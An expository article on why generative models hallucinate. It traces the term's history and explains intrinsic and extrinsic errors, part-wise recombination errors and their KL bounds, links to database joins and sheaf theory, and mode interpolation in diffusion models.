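# Hallucination in generative models: when plausible parts form an unrealistic whole

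## What does it mean for a generative model to hallucinate?

A generative model is a computer system that learns from examples, such as photographs or pages of text, and then produces new outputs of the same kind. A hallucination is an output that looks plausible but is unrealistic, untrue or unsupported by the material the user supplied. For example, an image model may draw a hand with smooth skin, correct shading and well-formed nails, but six fingers. A language model asked for further reading may cite a paper that does not exist, with a real author, a real journal and a title that suits the author's field. In both cases, each part is plausible by itself, and the error is in how the parts are combined.

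### Outputs as draws from a distribution

The same mathematics covers both cases. Researchers assume a true distribution, usually written q, that assigns a probability to every possible output. Ordinary photographs of hands get a fair amount, and grey static gets practically none. Nobody can write down a formula for q, and developers have only samples from it, which are the training data. *Higher-order Diffusion Sampling via Chebyshev Interpolation and Gauss--Seidel Iterations* (2026) describes the goal of a generative model as producing samples whose distribution is close to q. Training produces a second distribution, p, and the model generates an output by drawing a sample from p. Much of the theory of hallucination concerns outputs that have noticeable probability under p but little or none under q.

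To illustrate these terms, suppose the whole scientific literature consists of two papers, one on bees by Ames and one on tides by Brandt, and people cite the bee paper somewhat more often.

| Reference | True distribution q | Model's distribution p |
|---|---|---|
| Ames, paper on bees | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Ames, paper on tides | 0 | 0.05 |
| Brandt, paper on bees | 0 | 0.05 |
| Brandt, paper on tides | 0.40 | 0.35 |

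Each column of numbers is a joint distribution, which gives the probabilities of whole references, author and title together. A marginal distribution gives the probabilities of one part, ignoring the rest, and is found by adding the relevant rows. Ames has a marginal probability of 0.60 + 0 = 0.60 under q and 0.55 + 0.05 = 0.60 under p. The marginals for Brandt and for both titles also match, but one in ten references drawn from p is to a paper that does not exist.

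The support of a distribution is the set of outputs to which it gives more than zero probability. Here the support of q contains two references and the support of p contains all four. A mode is a region of concentrated probability, separated from any other mode by regions of low probability. The two real references are modes of p, because changing one into the other a part at a time means passing through a pairing with a probability of only 0.05. In a large collection of animal photographs, cats might form one mode and dogs another, with hardly any real photographs in between.

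### How language models and diffusion models produce an output

A language model usually writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. The method rests on the chain rule of probability, which Chen (2026), in *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations*, presents as one way to keep the exact probability of an output computable:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

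Each factor is the probability of the next token given all the tokens before it, which is all the network computes. The network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one and appends it to the text. The network then runs again on the longer text. In the toy literature, the model generates the author first, then the title conditional on the author. Once the text reads "Ames", the model continues with the paper on tides with probability 0.05 / 0.60, or about one time in twelve.

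A diffusion model, the usual kind of image generator, works on the whole picture at once. In training, the software adds random noise to real images in many small steps until only noise remains, and the model learns to reverse the process. Generation starts from pure noise. *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models* (2025) writes each backward step as a sum of three terms: one proportional to the current noisy image, one that depends on the score function, and some fresh noise. The score function is the gradient of the log-probability density at the current noise level, ∇ₓ log pₜ(x). It gives, for every pixel, the direction and size of the change that would make the noisy image more probable. For a single number drawn from a bell curve with mean 5 and variance 1, the score at x is 5 − x. At 7 the score is −2, which pushes the number down, and at 4 it is +1, which pushes it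 up. For images, nobody knows the true score, so a neural network estimates it from the training samples. According to *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), this reduces generation to regression, which means fitting a function to data, and a version of the method for discrete data can also generate text.

A language model produces correct and invented references by the same steps, which don't include checking the finished reference against a library catalogue. Image generators likewise don't compare a finished picture of a hand with a real one.

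### The word, from fingerprints to chatbots

The first researchers to use the word "hallucination" for images applied it to everything their systems produced, good or bad. Mjolsness (1986), in *Neural Networks, Pattern Recognition, and Fingerprint Hallucination*, designed a neural network to turn noisy fingerprints into clean ones. The first stage was to get clean, fingerprint-like patterns out of random input, which Mjolsness called "hallucination" (Pearson, 2024, *Why “Hallucination”?*). Today's diffusion models also turn random input into clean images.

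In *Hallucinating Faces*, Baker and Kanade (2000) kept the favourable sense of the word. Their algorithm enlarged images of 12 by 16 pixels, barely recognisable as faces, to 96 by 128. For each pixel of the new image, it found the training face that looked most similar at that spot in low resolution and used that face's fine detail as a guide. The extra pixels were "in effect, hallucinated", as intended. In tests, the method clearly beat a standard interpolation technique on faces. It made little difference on random images and did worse on a set of mostly outdoor scenes, because it had learned only what faces look like.

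In work on text, "hallucination" meant a fault from the start. Tait's 1982 Cambridge dissertation, *Automatic summarising of English texts*, described a "hallucination of matches" in FRUMP, an earlier text-analysis program that could find the story it was searching for regardless of what the text contained. Tait objected mainly that the program gave no sign of difficulty, and thought it would have been better to produce no analysis than a confident wrong one. Pearson treats the image and text usages as having developed separately.

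The use of the word for text returned with neural networks. In a 2015 blog post, the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy described models that "hallucinate" plausible web addresses and mathematical proofs. The word was next used in machine translation. The table of definitions in *AI Hallucinations* (2024) begins with Koehn and Knowles's 2017 description of fluent translations unrelated to the input. *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018) reserved the word for translations "completely untethered from the source material". By 2020, researchers on automatic summarisation were using it for any content that the original document did not support.

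All these definitions assume a source text, but people often ask a chatbot questions without supplying one. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) therefore defines hallucination as content that is fluent and grammatical but factually wrong or unsupported by external evidence. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) describes the same shift from faithfulness to a document towards accuracy about the world. Researchers still disagree about which standard to apply, and some reject the word "hallucination" because it suggests that a machine perceives things.

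### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

Surveys still use a distinction from the older, source-based tradition. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) calls a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if the source neither supports nor contradicts it. In its example, a news text reports that the US regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary that dates the approval to 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination. A summary that adds that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, which the text doesn't mention, contains an extrinsic one.

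The distinction goes back at least to *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), which drew it a little differently. For each of 500 BBC news articles, three trained annotators read five one-sentence summaries, four by neural systems and one by a journalist, and marked every stretch of words that the article didn't support. More than 70% of the summaries contained hallucinations. Most were extrinsic, and over 90% of the extrinsic ones were factually wrong. These rates are for 2020 systems and are no guide to current models. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, and mentioned the mayor at the time, Boris Johnson, and a likely Labour rival, Sadiq Khan. One system's summary began "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", and another's referred to a "Nigel Goldsmith".

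Maynez and colleagues classified hallucinations by where their parts came from. They called "former London mayor" intrinsic because the system had built it from material in the article, and "Nigel" extrinsic because that name came from somewhere else. Ji and colleagues' later definition depends on whether the result conflicts with the source, so the two definitions can disagree. The article did not settle whether Khan had ever been mayor, so "former London mayor" is extrinsic on a strict reading of the later definition. The later definition has become the usual one, but the earlier one is more informative about how plausible parts come to form a bad whole, because it identifies errors made of genuine pieces in the wrong arrangement.

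An extrinsic hallucination can be true. One summary correctly dated the election to 2016, a year the article did not give, and Maynez and colleagues call such additions factual hallucinations. Ji and colleagues even count a real e-mail address that a model reproduces from its training data, because the address is not in the user's input. This follows from treating the input as the only source, though it is strange if hallucination is taken to mean falsehood.

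If there is no input document, an evaluator has to compare the output with something else. Alansari and Luqman use a reference answer. A model that names Charles Dickens as the author of *Pride and Prejudice* contradicts that answer, which is an intrinsic error. A model that correctly names Jane Austen but adds that she finished the manuscript in 1797 goes beyond the answer, which is an extrinsic error. The invented reference can also be either kind. If the user pastes in a bibliography and the model moves a title from one author to another, the error is intrinsic. If the model adds a paper that the bibliography neither lists nor rules out, the error is extrinsic.

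### Errors copied from the training data

A model may also produce a false output by accurately copying its training data. Suppose that a hundred web pages give a chemist's birthday as 3 March when the true date is 9 October. A model that answers "3 March" has learned its data correctly, and the error came from the pages. If no page gives 3 March and the model produces that date anyway, the error arose in the model. The user sees the same answer in both cases, but the remedies differ. Better data would fix the first error. The second can occur even when every training example is true, and explaining it requires a theory of how models generalise.

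Some writers count mistakes copied from training data as hallucinations. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026), for example, lists incorrect, mislabelled and outdated training data among the sources of hallucination. HALoGEN, a 2025 benchmark that breaks outputs into single checkable statements, also counts copied mistakes but, as Liu and colleagues note, records separately whether the wrong fact was in the training data. Recording this separately seems better, because we cannot tell from a single overall error rate how much of the problem better data would remove.

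In an intermediate case, the training data are true but can still teach a system to hallucinate. The journalists' summaries in the BBC collection often include correct details that the articles lack, because the journalists knew more than they had put into the articles. A system trained on these pairs learns to add details that the article doesn't contain, but it lacks the journalists' knowledge, so its additions may be false. Ji and colleagues regard this mismatch between source and target text as the main way data cause hallucination.

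### Impossible wholes and false statements

Even when neither error is copied, the six-fingered hand differs from the wrong birthday. The hand is an unrealistic whole, and anyone who knows what hands look like can reject it on sight, without knowing whose it is. A few people do have six fingers, so such a hand is very rare rather than impossible, but a model that drew one in every twenty pictures would still draw them far too often. The sentence that gives the chemist's birthday as 3 March is entirely realistic. It has the same form as the true sentence, and some other chemist was surely born on that day, so the mistake can be found only by checking a record of this chemist's birth.

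The hand has almost no probability under any sensible choice of the distribution q. The false sentence about the birthday lies well within the support of q if q describes the sentences that people plausibly write, but outside it if q covers only true sentences.

Like the hand, the invented reference combines parts that occur in real examples but do not belong together. It also resembles the birthday, because the author might have written that paper, and only checking a catalogue would show that they didn't. An explanation that works for the hand may therefore fail for the reference, and is even less likely to work for the birthday. A model can learn that a hand has five fingers from pictures of other people's hands, but it cannot learn this chemist's birthday from records of other people's birthdays.

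## How can plausible parts make an implausible whole?

The six-fingered hand and the invented reference both look right to anyone who checks them one part at a time. Rathkopf (2026), in *From Hallucination to Reliability*, calls such outputs "locally plausible yet globally flawed" and adds the example of a weather forecast that looks accurate but breaks a conservation law. We can make the idea exact by comparing the set of outputs that pass a check of their parts with the set of outputs that are realistic as wholes.

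### A definition in terms of parts

Write an output as a list of components, x = (x₁, …, xₙ). The components might be pixels, letters, or the author, journal and title of a reference. A part A is a group of positions in the list, and S is the collection of parts to check, which together must cover the whole output. Let x[A] stand for what x contains at the positions in A, and q(x[A]) for the marginal probability of that content under the true distribution q. The outputs that pass the check form the set

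L = { x : q(x[A]) > 0 for every part A in S }

Every output in the support of q belongs to L, because the sum that gives q(x[A]) includes q(x) itself. L may also contain outputs that lie outside the support, and these are the recombination errors. Each of their parts occurs in some realistic output, but the whole does not. (The term is not a standard one.)

In the two-paper literature of Ames and Brandt, the parts are the author and the title. L contains all four references but the support of q contains only two, so "Ames, paper on tides" and "Brandt, paper on bees" are recombination errors. A picture of grey static is also outside the support of any distribution of photographs, but it is not a recombination error, because patches of static don't occur in photographs either.

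Real distributions rarely contain exact zeros, so we can choose a small threshold ε and call x a recombination error if q(x) ≤ ε but q(x[A]) > ε for every part. Suppose that Ames wrote a note on tides, and that it accounts for 0.1% of citations. The pairing is then no longer an error under the strict definition, but it is still one with ε = 0.01, because Ames and tides each appear in more than 1% of citations and the combination does not.

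The example also shows that the threshold wrongly classifies some rare but real outputs as hallucinations. The threshold must also suit the size of the output. Any particular sequence of 100 fair coin tosses is valid but has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, so ε has to be smaller than that. For images, where q is a density, parts and wholes need separate thresholds because densities over different numbers of pixels are not comparable. Some researchers on diffusion models apply a threshold only to the density of the whole output, which would count static as a hallucination too.

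### Four examples by counting

In this example, a string of eight bits is valid if it has an even number of 1s. Of the 256 possible strings, 128 are valid, and q gives each valid string the same probability. Any seven of the bits behave like fair coin tosses, because each of their 128 patterns appears in exactly one valid string, with the eighth bit making the count even. So even if the parts include every group of seven bits, all 256 strings pass the check, and the 128 with an odd number of 1s are recombination errors.

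A generator that tosses a separate coin for each bit therefore fails half the time, because it chooses each bit independently of the others. A generator that follows the chain rule also writes the string one bit at a time, but it never fails if it tosses coins for the first seven bits and then sets the eighth to make the count even.

In *Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained image models on parity and on a digit puzzle. Each picture in the puzzle shows two rows of two digits, and the rows have equal sums, as in 2 + 9 = 7 + 4. Of the 10,000 possible combinations of four digits, 670 follow this rule, so digits drawn independently and uniformly will break it 93.3% of the time.

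Lu and colleagues state that any two symbols in these systems are independent. This is exactly true of parity but only roughly true of the digits. A valid picture has two zeros in its top row with probability 1/670, or 0.15%, whereas independence would make it 0.67%. But every pair of digits occurs in every pair of positions in some valid picture, so with pairs as the parts, L contains all 10,000 pictures, and 9,330 of them are recombination errors.

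The next example is more extreme, because no whole passes the check. Each of three yes/no values must differ from the other two. Any two can differ, but the third must then match one of them. The mathematician Ernst Specker turned this into a parable, which *Contextuality beyond the Kochen-Specker theorem* (2016) quotes in the version from *Specker's Parable of the Over-protective Seer* (Liang, Spekkens and Wiseman, 2010). A seer shows each of his daughter's suitors three boxes and asks which contain a gem. Since there are only two possible answers, every suitor predicts the same thing for at least two boxes, and the seer orders him to open two such boxes. One always turns out to be full and the other empty, so no suitor ever wins.

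Here L is empty, and no distribution over whole outputs could have produced the pairs. Six of the eight possible assignments satisfy two of the three pairs, and the other two satisfy none. Every output a generator produces must therefore violate at least one pair, though which one can vary. *Contextuality* (Abramsky, 2020) gives a visual analogue, the Penrose tribar, which is a drawing of a triangle made of three beams. Each corner could be built on its own, but the complete triangle cannot exist as a solid object.

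In the last example, the two papers by Ames and Brandt are in the same journal, the *Island Review*. We store the references as two lists, one pairing authors with journals and the other pairing journals with titles. To rebuild the references, we join every entry in the first list to every entry in the second that has the same journal.

| Author | Journal | Title | In the original list? |
|---|---|---|---|
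| Ames | *Island Review* | Paper on bees | Yes |
| Ames | *Island Review* | Paper on tides | No |
| Brandt | *Island Review* | Paper on bees | No |
| Brandt | *Island Review* | Paper on tides | Yes |

The procedure turns two references into four. If the two papers had appeared in different journals, it would have returned the original two, because each journal would have matched only one paper.

### A limit on the error rate

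Suppose that a generator draws its outputs from some distribution m, for example by choosing each part independently. Its error rate is the probability, under m, of producing something outside the support of q. We can bound that rate by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution approximates another:

KL(q‖m) = Σ q(x) · log[ q(x) / m(x) ]

The sum runs over V, the support of q, and the logarithm is the natural one. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows as m gives less probability to outputs that are common under q. The bound is

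error rate ≤ 1 − exp(−KL(q‖m))

The proof needs only Jensen's inequality, which for logarithms means that the average of the logarithms of some numbers is never greater than the logarithm of their average. Applied to the ratios m(x)/q(x), weighted by q, it gives

−KL(q‖m) = Σ q(x) · log[ m(x) / q(x) ] ≤ log Σ q(x) · [ m(x) / q(x) ] = log m(V)

Here m(V) is the probability that the generator produces a valid output. It is therefore at least exp(−KL(q‖m)), and the error rate is 1 − m(V). m(V) equals this bound when the ratio m(x)/q(x) is the same for every valid output, which happens when q is m restricted to the valid outputs and rescaled to sum to 1.

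The parity example meets this condition. Every valid string has probability 1/128 under q and 1/256 under independent coin tosses, so each ratio q(x)/m(x) is 2. The divergence is therefore log 2, and the bound is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. The table compares the bound with the actual error rate in this and three other cases.

| Example | How the generator draws the parts | Error rate | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
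| Even parity on eight bits | A fair coin for each bit | 50% | 50% |
| Equal digit sums | Four uniform digits | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Equal digit sums | Each digit with its frequency in valid pictures | 92.9% | 93.1% |
| Ames (60%) and Brandt (40%) | Author and title separately | 48% | 49% |

In valid pictures, middle digits such as 4 and 5 are somewhat more common than 0 and 9. A generator that learns these frequencies perfectly, but not the rule that joins the digits, lowers its error rate by less than half a percentage point, so better knowledge of the parts hardly helps without the rule.

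When a generator draws the parts independently and with the right frequencies, the divergence measures how strongly the parts depend on one another in the real data. It adds up over separate rules. For a page of ten separate parity strings, the divergence from independent coin tosses is 10 log 2, and a generator that tosses coins gets at least one string wrong on 99.9% of pages.

The proof assumes nothing about how m was produced, so the bound also applies to trained networks. Standard language model training reduces an estimate of this divergence, up to a constant. But the bound is too loose to be very useful for long texts. A divergence of 0.01 per token adds up to 5 over 500 tokens, which allows an error rate of up to 99.3%, though the true rate might be far lower. A model can also have a low error rate despite a large divergence. A generator that always prints the same valid string never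 makes an error, but its divergence from q is infinite because it gives no probability to any other valid string.

### Splitting and gluing in other fields

The mathematics behind these examples comes largely from database theory, sheaf theory and the study of graphical models. Researchers in those fields originally developed it to store tables efficiently, to understand how local information determines global structure, and to compute with large probability distributions.

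Database designers split large tables into smaller ones to avoid storing the same fact many times, and rebuild the large table with an operation called a natural join. *The Theory of Joins in Relational Databases* warns in its abstract that the result "may not be what one expects", and gives efficient algorithms for checking. Database theorists call a join lossless if it returns exactly the original table. Otherwise it returns extra rows, called spurious tuples. The two false references in the *Island Review* are spurious tuples. A designer could prevent them by giving each paper an identification number and including it in both lists, since the number determines the author and the title.

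Abramsky (2012), in *Relational Databases and Bell's Theorem*, notes that the join of a table's pieces always contains the original table and may also contain extra rows, called spurious tuples. He also turns a probability distribution into an ordinary table by keeping its support and discarding the probabilities. If we do this to q, the join of the pieces is L and the spurious tuples are exactly the recombination errors.

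*Quantifying the Loss of Acyclic Join Dependencies* (Kenig and Weinberger, 2022) measures this loss as the number of spurious rows divided by the number of original rows. For the two references that share a journal, the ratio is 1. In the paper's example, a table pairs N different values in one column with N different values in another. Splitting the columns and rejoining them produces N² rows. A list of 100 references, each with a different author and title, would grow to 10,000, of which 9,900 would be spurious.

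Sheaf theory is the mathematics of assembling local data into a global description. *Prospects for inconsistency detection using large language models and sheaves* (Huntsman, Robinson and Huntsman, 2024) explains it with copies of a picture cut up in different ways. Fragments that agree wherever they overlap can be glued back into the picture. In a sheaf, pieces that agree on their overlaps always fit together in exactly one way. When this condition doesn't hold, gluing can fail either because no whole fits the pieces or because several do.

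The seer's boxes fail because no whole is consistent with all the parts. Huntsman and colleagues give a verbal example of the same failure: the earth is flat, the earth has a blue sky, and flat planets have red skies. Any two of these can be true together, but not all three. They propose using language models to rate the consistency of small groups of claims, then combining the ratings with sheaf methods to find contradictions in laws and other large bodies of text. A more recent application, Grant and Wang's *Gluing Local Contexts into Global Meaning* (2026), concerns whether a language model represents paraphrases consistently, which is a different problem from hallucination.

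In the parity example, more than one distribution fits the same parts. The even strings, the odd strings and all 256 strings together give three different distributions with identical marginals on every group of seven bits. A learner that knew all those marginals perfectly still could not tell from them which distribution is the true one. The *Island Review* lists are ambiguous in the same way, since they fit the true pair of references, the swapped pair and all four together.

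In graphical models, a graph records which variables depend directly on one another. Wainwright, Jaakkola and Willsky define two sets of marginals for such a graph in *MAP estimation via agreement on trees*. The marginal polytope contains every collection of one-variable and two-variable marginals that a single distribution over all the variables could produce. The local polytope contains every collection in which the marginals agree about the variables they share, so it includes the marginal polytope. The two coincide on a tree, which is a graph without loops. On graphs with loops the local polytope can be larger, but it is easier to compute with. The number of inequalities that define it grows at most as the square of the number of variables, while the number needed for the marginal polytope grows much faster.

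The gap between the two polytopes includes milder cases than the seer's boxes. Let a, b and c be yes/no values, each equally likely to be yes or no. Suppose one table has a equal to b 80% of the time, a second has b equal to c 80% of the time, and a third has a different from c 80% of the time. The tables give each variable the same probabilities, but no distribution over all three variables can match them. Whenever a differs from c, either a differs from b or b differs from c. Each of those happens only 20% of the time, so a can differ from c at most 40% of the time.

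Abramsky gives the general rule that if N statements cannot all be true at once, their probabilities sum to at most N − 1. Here the sum is 2.4, above the limit of 2. Quantum physics produces tables that break this rule, but they involve no contradiction because nobody can measure all the quantities at once.

### When checking the parts is enough

If each new tile in a row of dominoes only has to match the one before it, and the supply of tiles is unlimited, then checking every pair of neighbouring tiles is enough to check the whole row. More generally, checking the parts is enough when q factorises over a decomposable graph and the parts are the graph's cliques.

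A clique is a group of nodes that are all connected to one another and that no further node could join. A graph is decomposable if its cliques have an order in which the overlap between each clique and all the earlier ones lies inside a single earlier clique. These overlaps are the separators. According to *Sampling decomposable graphs using a Markov chain on junction trees* (2011), this is equivalent to every loop of four or more nodes having a shortcut across it. When the dependencies in q follow such a graph, q has the form

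q(x) = ∏ q(x[C]) / ∏ q(x[D])

where C runs over the cliques and D over the separators. For three dominoes, this is the probability of the first pair times the probability of the second pair, divided by the probability of the tile they share.

Recombination errors therefore cannot occur. Take the cliques as the parts, and let x be any output in L. Every factor in the numerator is positive by the definition of L. Every separator lies inside a clique, so its marginal probability is at least as large as the clique's, and the denominator is also positive. Hence q(x) > 0, so x is in the support of q. Since L always contains the support, the two sets are equal.

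Both conditions matter. The author, journal and title of a reference can form a decomposable graph with the journal in the middle, but q factorises over it only if the author carries no further information about the title once we know the journal. In the *Island Review* the author determines the title, so the theorem doesn't apply. The seer's boxes form a triangle, which is also decomposable, but its only clique is the set of all three boxes, so the pairs aren't cliques.

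Atserias and Kolaitis (2020), in *Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings*, prove a related theorem about when some whole must exist. Tables that agree on their overlaps are guaranteed to come from a common whole exactly when the parts form an acyclic hypergraph, which means that we can arrange the parts as a tree in which the parts containing any given component are all connected. Vorob'ev had proved a version for probability distributions in 1962. Beeri, Fagin and colleagues (1983) worked out the database version in *On the Desirability of Acyclic Database Schemes*, apparently without knowing of Vorob'ev's result. The theorem guarantees only that a whole exists. The *Island Review* lists satisfy its condition, but joining them still produces two false references.

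If q does not factorise, the right-hand side of the formula still defines a distribution m, with the correct marginal for every clique. Kenig and Weinberger prove that m has the smallest KL divergence from q of all the distributions that factorise over the graph. They also prove that, if every row of the original table is equally likely, the rejoined table has at least exp(KL(q‖m)) times as many rows. The share of spurious rows is therefore at least 1 − exp(−KL(q‖m)). The same expression is the upper bound on the error rate, the probability that a sample from m is spurious. For the *Island Review*, the share and the error rate are both one half. In other tables the share can be much larger than the error rate, because m may spread a little probability over many spurious rows. Kenig and Weinberger found that the divergence alone does not set a general upper limit on the number of such rows.

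### What counts as a part?

Whether an output is a recombination error depends on how we divide it into parts. If the parts are single letters, almost any string of letters passes the check, and pages of gibberish count as recombination errors. If the only part is the whole output, L equals the support of q and no output is a recombination error. Making the parts larger can only shrink L, because if a larger part occurs, so do the smaller parts within it. Adding the author-title pair to the parts of a reference removes both false *Island Review* entries from L, even though the references are unchanged.

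This is a serious objection to treating recombination error as a property of an output alone. The term has meaning only relative to S, which must be stated. Huntsman and colleagues face a similar choice in deciding which groups of claims to compare, and they call it crucial. Checking becomes infeasible with too many connections and reveals little with too few.

There are two reasonable ways to choose the parts. One is to take them from the generator. If a system draws the author and the title separately, those are the natural parts, and L is the set of outputs the system cannot rule out. The other is to vary the size of the parts and report the smallest size at which an error becomes visible. That size is all eight bits for parity, the author and title together for the invented reference, and a patch large enough to show all the fingers for the six-fingered hand. A system limited to small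 parts is likely to make errors that are visible only in large ones.

The definition also requires each part to appear in the same position in some realistic output. A portrait with an eye in the middle of the chin is therefore not a recombination error, even if the eye itself looks realistic, because eyes do not occur there in real portraits. To include such cases, we would have to accept a part that occurs anywhere in a realistic output. That is usually the better choice for text, since the same phrase can begin or end a sentence.

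Another difficulty is that developers have only samples from q. Suppose the training data contain 64 of the 128 even strings. Of the 192 strings missing from the data, 64 are valid and 128 are recombination errors. If we used the training data in place of q, the 64 valid strings would count as errors too. The definition is therefore easy to apply to puzzles whose rule we know, but hard to apply to photographs or research papers.

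It also misses statements that are possible but false, such as the chemist's wrong birthday, unless we restrict q to true sentences. The wrong date then counts as a recombination error, since the name and the date each occur in true sentences. But this groups the birthday with the six-fingered hand, even though a model can learn the rule about hands from other examples and can't learn the chemist's birthday that way. Rathkopf rejects the data distribution as a standard and argues that a scientific model's output is in error when it misrepresents the thing under study, whether or not it resembles the data.

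## Do image models invent things by blending nearby examples?

An image model trained on data that fall into separate clusters, or modes, may still produce outputs from the empty space between them. Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) call this mode interpolation in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, and were the first to propose it as an explanation for the extra fingers that image models draw. Their evidence is strong for artificial data in one or two dimensions and much weaker for pictures.

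### The definition

Aithal and colleagues count an output as a hallucination if its density under the true distribution falls below a threshold:

H_ε(q) = { x : q(x) < ε }

They set ε to zero or to a number "well beyond numerical precision". All other outputs form the ε-support set, S_ε(q). Mode interpolation occurs when a model produces

θx + (1 − θ)y

for some θ between 0 and 1, where x and y are in S_ε(q) but the result is in H_ε(q). If real values cluster around 1 and 2, an output of 1.5 is a mode interpolation with θ = 1/2. For images, the formula averages two pictures pixel by pixel, like a double exposure.

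Researchers cannot apply this definition directly to photographs because the density q is unknown. Tian, Jin and colleagues (2025) could therefore still write in *RODS* that hallucination "lacks a formal definition". In image experiments, researchers instead check whether the pictures obey a rule or rely on the judgement of human annotators.

### An older result about continuous generators

Researchers had already seen a version of this problem in generative adversarial networks (GANs), an earlier kind of image generator that turns random numbers into a picture in a single pass. *Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Khayatkhoei, Elgammal and Singh, 2018) gives an example in which the real data take only the values −2 and +2, and the network's input is a random number between −1 and 1. Because the network computes a continuous function, if one input gives −2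 and another gives +2, the inputs between them must give every value in between.

A steeper function makes fewer errors. If the slope never exceeds L, crossing a gap of 4 takes a stretch of input at least 4/L long. The input range has length 2, so at least 2/L of the outputs are wrong, or 2% when L is 100. A single network can avoid these errors only by never producing one of the two values. Khayatkhoei and colleagues instead use several generators, one for each region.

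In *Learning Disconnected Manifolds*, Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues (2020) proved a version for many dimensions. For two equally likely regions a distance D apart, a Gaussian input, and a generator that samples both regions equally, the share of bad outputs is at least about D/(√(2π)·L) when D/L is small. They also showed that if the generator stays fixed while the number of regions grows, the largest possible share of good outputs falls towards zero.

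A diffusion model that adds no noise during sampling is also a continuous function of its starting noise, so its probability of producing a sample in the gap cannot be exactly zero. But it runs its network many times, and the combined function can be far steeper than a single pass. The minimum probability set by the theorem may therefore be negligible for diffusion models, and we need another explanation for the errors they make.

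### Why a smooth score leaves samples in the gap

Aithal and colleagues look for that explanation in the score function. Take two Gaussian modes at 1 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. Near the end of sampling, when little noise remains, the true score is about −190 at 1.49 and about +190 at 1.51. A sample just to either side of the midpoint therefore gets a strong push towards the nearer mode.

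The network has to learn this jump from noisy training points. At low noise, almost none of them lie near 1.5, so errors there hardly affect the training loss. Neural networks also tend to learn smooth functions, so the learned score rises gradually from negative to positive and is close to zero over a wider stretch around the midpoint. A sample in that stretch gets only a weak push, and sampling can end before it reaches either mode.

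The same failure appears in the network's prediction of the final output, which it makes at every step. The correct prediction jumps from 1 to 2 as the noisy sample crosses the midpoint, but a smoothed version passes through 1.5.

For a mixture of Gaussians, the true score has an exact formula. Aithal and colleagues found that the learned score was smoother than the true one between the modes, particularly in the last 20 of the 1,000 steps. When they ran the sampler with the true score instead of the network, the interpolated outputs disappeared. This control is the best evidence in the paper because it changes only the score. It shows that the errors come from the learned score, but not that its smoothness causes them.

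Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026), in *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, tested the smoothness hypothesis more directly. They trained networks on three narrow Gaussians and made the learned score smoother, either by penalising large network weights or by using less training data. Both changes put more outputs in the gaps between the Gaussians. Both probably also make a network less accurate in other ways, so the test supports the hypothesis but doesn't fully isolate the effect of smoothness.

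They also prove a lower bound on the model's density at a point x that lies a distance d from a region of real data:

p(x) ≥ C · exp(−S·d − L·d²/2)

Here C is the lowest density at the edge of the region, S is the largest size of the learned score, and L is the fastest rate at which the score changes. The score is the slope of the log-density, so a limit on the score also limits how quickly the density can fall. A smooth score therefore guarantees some leakage. A less smooth score doesn't necessarily reduce leakage, because a larger L lowers the guaranteed minimum but may leave the actual density unchanged.

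### Gaussians in a line and in a grid

In their first experiment, Aithal and colleagues trained a diffusion model on 50,000 points from three Gaussians centered at 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. They drew 100 million samples from the model because outputs in the gaps between the Gaussians were rare. The model produced some samples in these gaps even though no training points lay there, and it produced fewer of them farther from the centers. More training data and more sampling steps both made these samples rarer.

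Moving the third mode from 3 to 4 left far fewer samples between the second and third modes than between the first and second. In the GAN theorem, by contrast, a wider gap raises the minimum error rate. This further suggests that the theorem does not describe what limits diffusion models in practice.

The second experiment used 25 Gaussians in a square grid and 100,000 training points. The stray outputs lay along the lines between nearest neighbours and hardly ever on the diagonals. Rotating the grid into a diamond did not change this, so the pattern depends on which Gaussians are close together, not on the direction of the axes.

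*Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM* (Ashiq, Arora and colleagues, 2026) explains why the diagonals between modes stay empty. When four modes form the corners of a rectangle, the squared distances from any point to two opposite corners add up to the same total as those to the other two. A sample halfway between two diagonal modes therefore can't be far from the other two, so samples never get caught between a diagonal pair alone.

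### The sampler matters too

Ashiq and colleagues also found that the error rate depends heavily on how the model generates its samples. DDPM, the original method, adds fresh noise at each backward step. DDIM, a faster method, adds none, so the starting noise determines the result. With the same trained network on the 25-mode grid, 7.8% of DDIM samples ended between modes, compared with 0.5% of DDPM samples.

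They prove that, late in sampling, a DDIM sample moves onto the line between its two nearest modes. The midpoint of that line is an unstable balance point, like the top of a ridge. A sample near it would eventually move away, but it moves slowly at first, so it may run out of steps. The noise in DDPM pushes the sample away from the midpoint. In the experiment, 9.9% of DDIM samples came close to a midpoint during the final steps, and about three quarters of those ended as errors. For DDPM, 4.2% came close, and only a tenth of those ended as errors.

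Taking more DDIM steps did not close the gap between the two methods, but adding a few noisy steps at the end lowered the DDIM error rate.

Ashiq and colleagues derive the ridge from the exact score, and their appendix explains why this is consistent with the finding that the exact score produces no errors. With the exact score, the two sampling methods have the same output distribution, and practically no samples are near a midpoint late in the process. Errors in a learned score put samples there, and the sampling method determines how many leave.

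### Shapes and hands

Aithal and colleagues built a dataset called Simple Shapes to look for the same effect in pictures. Each black-and-white image has three columns. The first may contain a triangle, the second a square and the third a pentagon, each with probability one half. None of the 5,000 training images contains the same shape twice, but about 5% of the generated images did, for example with one square near the top and another near the bottom.

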